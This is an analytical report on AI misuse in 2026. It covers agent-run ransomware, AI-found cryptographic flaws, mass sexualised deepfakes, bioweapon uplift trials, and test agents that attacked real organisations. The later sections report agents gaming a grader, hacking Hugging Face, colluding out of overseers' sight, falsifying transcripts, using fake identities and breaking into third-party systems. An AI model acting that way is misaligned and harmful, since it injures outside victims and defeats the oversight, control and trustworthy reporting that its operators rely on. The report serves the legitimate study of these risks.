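According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated by September 2026. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Some attackers ran their agents on stolen AI accounts, so another company paid for the computing. This brings the attacker's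 computing cost close to zero in the formula for the smallest target worth attacking.

### JadePuffer

In May 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig described an intrusion in which an AI agent took over after the attacker broke in, then used stolen credentials to find a database and copy its contents (Alger, 2026). In July Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware attack that a language model had run from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls the operator JadePuffer and reconstructs the attack from more than 600 pieces of code that the agent sent.

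The agent entered through a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The flaw it used had been on a US government list of actively exploited flaws since May 2025. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured files, which suggests this first server was a decoy for observing attackers. The agent searched it for passwords, account keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then used it to attack the real target, an unnamed victim's database server.

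That server also ran a service that stored settings for the victim's other software. The agent attacked the service through a flaw known since 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. It also created an administrator account, but the login failed. After 31 seconds it sent new code that deleted the account and rebuilt it by another method, and the next login worked. The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and erased whole databases.

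The extortion was badly botched. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled that wallet or the model had reproduced the address from its training data. If the model had reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent also wrote in a code comment that the data had already been backed up elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

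The phrase "end to end" also needed qualifying. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that Clark later explained that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers that controlled the attack and held stolen data. The agent also had the database's top-level password, which it had not found during the attack. CyberScoop took this as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in.

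The password weakens the claim most, because anyone who holds the top-level password to a database that is open to the internet can encrypt or delete its contents with ordinary commands. The agent showed skill in diagnosing the failed login, but it did not have to work out how to get into the database. Sysdig had seen no attacks on other victims when it spoke to CyberScoop.

### The attack under the three tests

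By the removal test, this is an old crime, because extortionists were already attacking exposed databases and leaving ransom notes in them. Clark compares JadePuffer's contact address with those from earlier campaigns, whose operators reused the same address for thousands of victims. A simple script with the same password could also have destroyed this victim's data. A fixed script would have been less likely to recover from the failed login, but one attack cannot show how many others would disappear without AI.

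Clark concludes that a ransomware attack now requires only the money to run an agent. ZeroFox, another security company, argues that a shortage of people who could link the stages of an attack had probably limited the supply of ransomware for years. Even criminals who rent ransomware have to get it into a victim's network, and an agent can do some of that work. JadePuffer is weak evidence that beginners can now carry out an entire attack, because its agent started with the password and later lost the encryption key.

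By the defence test, automation makes little difference to preventing an attack but makes one harder to interrupt. The victim could have blocked most of the agent's routes by installing updates, replacing the default key and keeping the database's administrator login off the internet. Heath Renfrow, an executive at a breach-recovery company, said in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) that the outcome for victims is the same with or without AI, but that defenders lose time if an agent does several hours' work in minutes. A security team that takes two hours to answer an alert can interrupt a break-in that lasts all afternoon, but not one that lasts twenty minutes.

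Agents also create new clues. JadePuffer's agent filled its code with plain-language comments explaining what it was doing, which human attackers rarely do and defenders can search for, though an attacker could have the comments removed. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used agents to check whether security products detected its malicious code, and to rewrite any detected code until the products no longer recognised it. Detection used to slow attackers down because they had to build new tools. Anthropic thinks capable groups could now, at least in theory, change their code faster than defenders can release new ways to detect it.

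JadePuffer is still malicious use by the offender test, because a person set out to extort money and picked the victim. But Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so outsiders don't know whether the operator wanted the databases erased. Extortionists usually have a reason to keep the decryption key, because victims will stop paying if nobody gets their data back. Like Robert Morris with his worm, the operator may have intended the intrusion but not all the damage.

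Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same contact address appeared in a second attack on the Langflow server in July. This time the operator used a purpose-built program that targeted about 180 types of file, including AI models and their training data. The program corrected the earlier mistake by protecting the encryption key in a way that would let the operator unlock the files later. When the program failed to download, the agent wrote and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes to get it running on the host machine.

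Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised AI model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. If the server was a decoy, nobody lost such a model in this attack. A person may have written or bought the better program, so it doesn't prove that the agent had learned from its mistake.

### When skill stops identifying the dangerous attacker

Investigators have often judged attackers by how difficult their actions are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tested this approach on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the techniques intruders use, from scouting a target to damaging it.

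They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, and accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used had a similarly weak correlation, at 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that might have indicated a well-funded group five years earlier. Guru and colleagues attribute this to help from AI, since a person no longer needs to master a technique to use it.

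Most attackers wanted the AI's help with preparation, and 69% used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The Chinese espionage group received the maximum score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to orchestration, which has no entry in ATT&CK. The group had built a system in which the AI linked the steps and decided what to try next.

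These results suggest that a complicated attack no longer shows that a highly trained person or a state was behind it. They do not show that skill has stopped mattering to the harm an attacker can do. The score partly measures how much Claude contributed, so an expert who needed help with one difficult step could score lower than a beginner who needed help with everything. Claude also graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who hands the whole job to an agent may give the same short instruction as a novice.

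The mapping offers some support for both the continuity and threshold views. Every recorded action fitted an existing entry in the catalogue, as expected under the continuity view, but a fixed list can hide an unfamiliar act, as the FBI's complaint categories can. The lack of an entry for orchestration is also ambiguous, because human teams have always decided what to try next and there was no need to list that in a catalogue of techniques. AI lets one person direct many such decisions at once, which changes labour and speed more than technique.

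### Whether AI also supplies new attacks

The extortionist, the Chinese group and JadePuffer all relied on familiar techniques. Collier and Clayton argue that criminals do this because they lack the time and trained staff to invent attacks. That explanation would weaken if AI could do the research.

Some attackers now use AI to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage operation whose AI agents searched for flaws around the clock. The agents examined a program's code, proposed a weakness, wrote an attack and tested it on a laboratory copy, repeating this until an attack worked. The operation found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A separate search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented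 flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack worked against at least four sites.

The espionage case only partly contradicts Collier and Clayton. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but they were studying in a school of computing, and one had interned at a security company. The activist is a better counterexample, because a single person with a political motive obtained both a new attack and the labour to use it. Both attacks used new flaws of kinds that researchers already look for, so neither was a new type of attack as SQL injection once was.

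The attackers in these cases did not use Anthropic's strongest models. In April 2026 the company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar abilities. Guru and colleagues describe the model as a sign that AI is moving towards finding and exploiting flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable model families, between December 2025 and August 2026.

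After someone finds a flaw in a program, turning it into a working attack takes further skilled work. This is partly why many flaws that software companies disclose never cause a break-in.

A model that is much better at exploitation would therefore make existing flaws more dangerous and give companies less time to install patches. This fits the threshold view well, but it gives less support to the idea that AI brings unfamiliar attacks.

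Cryptography provides stronger evidence of discovery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports two results that researchers obtained with Mythos Preview in July 2026. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that leaves out some of the scrambling steps. Neither affected any system in use.

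The HAWK result is easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only makes an attack faster, which is harder to confirm by running the attack. A computer can check a proof of the improvement, but experts still have to check that the theorem matches the claimed improvement.

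In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, working independently and testing models it had not released, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers do not have them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

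Here AI supplied knowledge that defenders lacked, not just cheap labour. Supporters of the continuity view can answer that mathematicians have broken ciphers before, that engineers replaced those ciphers, and that nobody has reported a crime that used these weaknesses. Many attacks that impress researchers, such as Rowhammer, never become useful to criminals, and outsiders cannot estimate the resources an attack would need without seeing the methods.

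However, the repair is larger than for most software flaws. A program's maker can patch a mistake and keep the design, but a weakness in the mathematics forces everyone who relies on it to move to a different system. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organisations may take longer. The two companies made their findings separately within a few months, so another developer with a comparable model could probably find such weaknesses too, and might not report them.

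## Abuses with little precedent in earlier software

Criminals and spies who used AI to break into computers mostly relied on techniques that defenders already knew. Past software crime is a weaker guide to two other kinds of misuse: making sexual images of real people and children, and getting help with biological or chemical weapons. A fair test compares AI image-making to photo editing and the sharing of real photographs, and AI help with weapons to what people could already find using a search engine and a library.

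### The Grok episode

People faked sexual images long before AI could generate them. In 1994 the British Parliament extended its law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that only look like photographs. The former child actor Mara Wilson wrote in The Guardian in January 2026 that people had used her picture in child abuse images, and that the same thing was happening to others because of AI.

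In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

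The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That suggests Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people.

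In producing these totals, the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. The figure for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500, and mistakes about age could widen that range. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images, but the figure is an estimate of sexualised images that probably show children, a looser category than the legal one.

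Even allowing for large errors, photo editing could not have produced this many images. If a competent person needs half an hour to fake one picture, 3 million pictures would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 years of full-time work. Under the removal test the offence is old, but almost none of these images would exist without AI.

Hughes and colleagues use the episode to distinguish harm that requires skill in adapting an AI tool from harm that a public product allows "out of the box". The business problems that limit most AI-assisted crime hardly arise here. A user who wants to humiliate a classmate doesn't need to cash out stolen money or trust a criminal partner. Users also don't crowd each other out, because any number of them can alter the same woman's photograph.

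The episode also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A request to undress the child in a photograph is recognisable as misuse without further context. Their argument still partly applies to pictures of adults, who may have agreed to the edit.

The ease of use has also brought in new offenders. In South Korea in 2024, people circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes through networks on the messaging service Telegram that covered more than 200 schools, universities and even the military. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child abuse images and has them removed. Before AI, schoolchildren could spread a real sexual photograph of a classmate only if they could get hold of one, but now they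 can make a fake from an ordinary portrait.

### What the counts for children show

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Videos increased the most, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. The foundation placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

The latest count covers only images. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.8 times the 2025 total.

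AI-generated images are still a small share of recorded child sexual abuse imagery. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images IWF recorded in 2025 were AI-generated, or 1%. Even if the pace of early 2026 lasted all year, the year's AI images would equal less than 3% of all abuse images recorded in 2025.

The real share could be higher. Analysts label an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it, so the most convincing fakes may pass as photographs. The IWF also cannot see what offenders make and keep on their own computers. But it actively searches for this material, so a rise in its count can partly reflect where analysts looked. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI misuse for scams, blackmail and intimate images as well documented but finds little systematic data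 on how common it is.

Reports from children have also risen. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

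### Why matching known images fails on new ones

For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) asked 43 experts who fight online abuse how AI was changing their work. The experts came from companies, charities, universities and other bodies, and took part in five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. Each workshop had eight to ten participants and covered one field, such as child safety or scams. Google ran the study in its own offices, which may have affected what participants said about technology companies.

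One child safety expert recalled seeing what offenders called a "new set of images" of a girl whose face many in the field knew. She had been abused years before and was now an adult. The pictures were almost photorealistic and showed things that had never happened. The expert considered this worse than other AI-generated abuse material.

Such images defeat the main technical defence, which is matching. When analysts confirm that a picture shows abuse, software calculates a short code from it, called a perceptual hash, and adds the code to a shared list. The code changes little if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. A platform then calculates the code of each upload and flags the upload when

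distance(code of upload, code of a listed image) ≤ a set limit.

This worked well because offenders kept recirculating an estimated few hundred thousand images. If 10,000 people share the same picture, an analyst has to look at it only once, and software can catch the other 9,999 copies. But if each person generates a different picture, no upload resembles anything on the list, and an analyst has to look at all 10,000. Adding those pictures to the list stops people from sharing them again but doesn't help software catch newly generated ones.

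In 2023, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for these reports, received a million in one day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. Staff coped because software grouped the copies together. If the images had all been different, the software could have grouped few of them.

Matching pictures against lists of known abuse images has also always missed new photographs of real abuse, so the gap is older than AI. But to produce an unlisted picture, an offender used to need access to a child, or at least time and editing skill. Instead of matching, platforms can train software to recognise abuse in new pictures. One participant in the workshops worried that such detectors would need rebuilding whenever offenders moved to a new type of image generator.

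The workshops on other subjects reached different conclusions. Scam experts expected AI to help both scammers and defenders and the balance between them to continue, because scam defences already had to deal with constantly changing content. Election experts thought AI would add only modestly to the large volume of falsehoods that nobody had been able to control. Kelley and colleagues conclude that AI disrupts established defences in child safety but accelerates an existing arms race in scams. One group of experts per field is thin evidence, but the contrast fits how the defences work.

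### Victim, injury and volume

Photo editing could already victimise people who never posed for the resulting image, but AI has made far more people worth targeting. The effort needed to make a good fake once went mostly into targeting public figures. The hate and harassment experts in the workshops described a shift towards teachers, pupils and other private individuals.

Much of the harm to survivors of recorded abuse also predates AI image generators. The IWF cites a 2017 Canadian survey in which nearly 70% of survivors lived in constant fear that someone who had seen real photographs of their abuse would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened.

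The fabricated scenes can harm survivors in ways that resharing does not. A survivor identified as Megan told The Guardian in 2024 that altered images could give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse. Offenders have also circulated AI models trained on images of a woman the IWF calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and was abused between the ages of three and eight. Taking down every existing picture of her would not end the supply, because anyone with such a model can make more. Photo editing could also falsify pictures of her, but someone would have to do the work again for each one.

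The IWF disputes some people's argument that a wholly invented child is no victim and that such images might even divert offenders from real children. It says that the models often learn from photographs of real abuse, and that viewing the images may lead to contact with children. For the second point it cites a 2021 Finnish survey of 5,171 users of abuse material, in which 44% said viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child and 37% said they had sought it. The survey had no comparison group and predates realistic AI images, so it cannot show whether synthetic material raises or lowers the risk, but the point about training holds without it.

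Abuse images of invented children can also harm real children indirectly. Investigators study such images for clues to a child's location, and time spent looking for invented children delays the search for real ones. A defendant may also claim that a genuine recording is computer-generated. The IWF knows of few such defences so far, though courts already face disputes about synthetic media.

Volume therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. The Grok episode involved an extraordinary volume of images, while in the IWF's records AI images are a small minority that does disproportionate damage. The images are a familiar problem by the offender test, because people wanted them and asked for them, but a new one by the defence test. The threshold view has better support here than in any of the figures on fraud.

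### Marginal risk and the library

A model that explains how a disease spreads is repeating what a textbook contains. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do with existing ones:

marginal risk = expected harm with AI and existing tools − expected harm with existing tools alone.

As critics of alarming demonstrations have pointed out, getting a chatbot to produce a dangerous-sounding answer proves little if a search engine would have found it in a minute. But the baseline for this comparison changes over time. Once people can download a capable open-weight model, a slightly better one poses little marginal risk, even if the two together have made the world much more dangerous than it was when people had only libraries.

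Uplift also depends on which step AI makes easier. Suppose, for illustration, that a would-be attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of forming a workable plan, 1 in 5 of getting the materials, 1 in 100 of making the weapon and 1 in 10 of using it successfully. The overall chance of an attack is the product of these, or 1 in 10,000. Perfect advice on planning could at most double that chance. Help that raised the chance of making the weapon from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would make an attack ten times as likely.

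### Trials with novices

Several trials have compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

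Later models helped more with written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model, without its safeguards, averaged 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems that can be solved at a computer.

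*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports much less dramatic results from a laboratory trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they attempted practical tasks resembling parts of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

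So few people finished that the trial could not rule out an important effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

The trial is the best evidence that good written answers do not automatically lead to skilled lab work. But it tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Its participants were beginners who had a few weeks, while a determined attacker might have some training and could take years. The average result for novices is also weak evidence about someone who already has half the necessary skills, who may benefit most from a patient adviser.

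Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did not wait for that result. They released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons. Anthropic did so with Opus 4, and OpenAI did so two months later with its ChatGPT agent. Failing to rule out a harm is much weaker evidence than showing it, and would be a poor reason to restrict a product over fraud. But with a weapon that might kill thousands, the first clear proof could be an attack. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, since acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed.

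### Materials and hands-on skill

Researchers who doubt that AI adds much danger argue that information was never the main barrier to biological attacks. An attacker needs equipment and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, including synthetic DNA if the supplier screens orders. The attacker also needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working beside an expert. Their standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths.

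Aum's scientists made mistakes they failed to diagnose, and the other side argues that a language model may be good at diagnosing such mistakes. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If people can put that much practical knowledge into words, some of what researchers call tacit knowledge was only hard to find.

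The two sides disagree more about whether AI advice can lower today's barriers than about the barriers themselves. Written tests cannot settle that question, because someone still has to notice what went wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the remedy skillfully. Advice also cannot supply a restricted material, though it might suggest ways to manage without it. A larger laboratory trial with current models and moderately trained participants would be more informative than another written test. If participants with AI finished the work far more often than those without it, the argument from tacit knowledge would be much weaker.

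The record of fraud cannot replace such a trial, because fraudsters want an income and so choose methods that pay repeatedly and avoid the attention a massacre would bring. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may need to succeed only once and may not care about getting away. Although the million complaints the FBI received in 2025 contain a great deal of information about fraudsters, they contain almost none about people with that aim.

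The obstacles differ just as much. A mass killer has no proceeds to cash out, and nobody sells finished biological weapons the way criminals sell ready-made scripts. So neither AI's small effect on beginners in the criminal forums nor its popularity among romance scammers is good evidence of how much it would help a would-be poisoner.

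## What AI agents did in 2026 that nobody had asked for

Fraudsters, extortionists and would-be poisoners intend harm. But in the summer of 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had attacked real companies or deceived real people when nobody wanted them to. Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. These incidents are the main evidence for the autonomy view. Investigators know much more about what the agents did than about why they did it.

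### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents attacked it while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are broken because the flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

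OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, and an agent could leave text there for other agents. During training in May, one agent had left a note asking for a missing file. Others then used the store to exchange messages and reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of the store in early July did not know how much it mattered. Their staff rebuilt the store, which unintentionally erased the messages, and testing resumed.

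On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack grew out of a search for ways to cheat on the test. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and it posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on one of the company's servers. By the afternoon another agent could run commands there, and hundreds had dropped other work to help. They reached private databases and code before many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended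 those runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, but other agents spent the following week breaking into OpenAI's research network.

The agents divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large computing budget issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents adopted words for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan, and they set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The system often failed. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky plan and went ahead when it got no reply.

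These agents gave away what they found, whereas human criminals needed escrow and vendor reviews before they could trade with strangers. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to get information for the others. Part of the explanation is that about 95% of them were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI had also trained models to work together on other tasks, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation began as a spillover from that training.

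### How outsiders investigated it

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works out what to do next. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

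Three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that about 5% of the attacking agents also ran on. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious trial runs, but they could have missed subtler ones.

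OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any information that was not already public. It paid no fee, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also disclose that they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

These limits cast little doubt on the basic events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm. They matter more for questions that depend on interpreting the traces, especially questions of motive.

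### What the agents were after

The first reports said the models had stolen answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, for example, said they had hacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the company's own investigators came to a similar view, that the agents seemed to have inferred that Hugging Face hosted the reference solutions.

However, most of the agents already had their flags. According to OpenAI, they had found a shortcut in public material about the test, but they had also read a paper describing a second check, on whether the agent had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days on what OpenAI calls "a failed metagame", trying to learn how a nonexistent grader worked and how to fool it, and searching Hugging Face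 for clues.

Wijk and colleagues had their AI assistants label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the reasoning trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials and infrastructure in general | 66 |
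| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The assistants judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these tags properly and think the two goals were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's own account includes both goals, since it also lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack.

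In every version, the agents were trying to pass a test, and no one has found a sign that they wanted money or wished Hugging Face harm. Which version is right still matters to other companies. If the agents were after answers, a company that holds no answers to AI tests has little to fear from a repeat, but if they would search anywhere for hints about an imaginary grader, a company can't tell from the value of its data whether it is a likely target.

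### Agents that held back

Some agents refused. One noted that others were gaining control of Hugging Face machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, according to OpenAI. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, and some of the remaining 50 or so may have been working on something else rather than refusing.

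Many of the agents that took part had noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another stopped because it had no permission to attack a third party, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A reply vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person). The reply came under the name of the agent that had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

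No agent told a human what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some saw no easy way to reach anyone, and others reasoned that reporting was not their task.

These traces are evidence against explaining the whole incident as agents taking their instructions too literally. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw, and many agents wrote down that limit before they crossed it. A longer list of prohibitions might still have stopped some of them.

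### Fake identities in a British test

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find protected data. To measure the most the models could do, its staff had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions the agents took against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs.

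In the worst run, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people harmful files and left instructions for other AI systems to obey. AISI's security team discovered this only after noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

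Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, which came from a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included at least one such action, compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 for the other five models. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the actions are not independent pieces of evidence.

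AISI made mistakes that encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, staff had paired the harder network with the wrong instructions, which led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The prompt contained no instruction to stay off the wider internet or to leave people alone. A reader of Schneier's blog quoted another line from the prompt, an instruction to keep trying different methods if the first one failed. Willison (2026) described the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other companies.

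Schneier's reading, that the agents found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, fits the published prompt better than it fits the rest of the evidence. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, and an agent that cleans up its posts after a challenge has at least registered the objection. Some agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct and the task could be done as intended. AISI says it cannot be sure when the agent believed its surroundings were real and when it believed they were part of the exercise.

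### Anthropic's revised explanation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. All four exercises came from the same outside partner. Each prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with AISI, which had allowed internet access on purpose.

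- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them apparently run by security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
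- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

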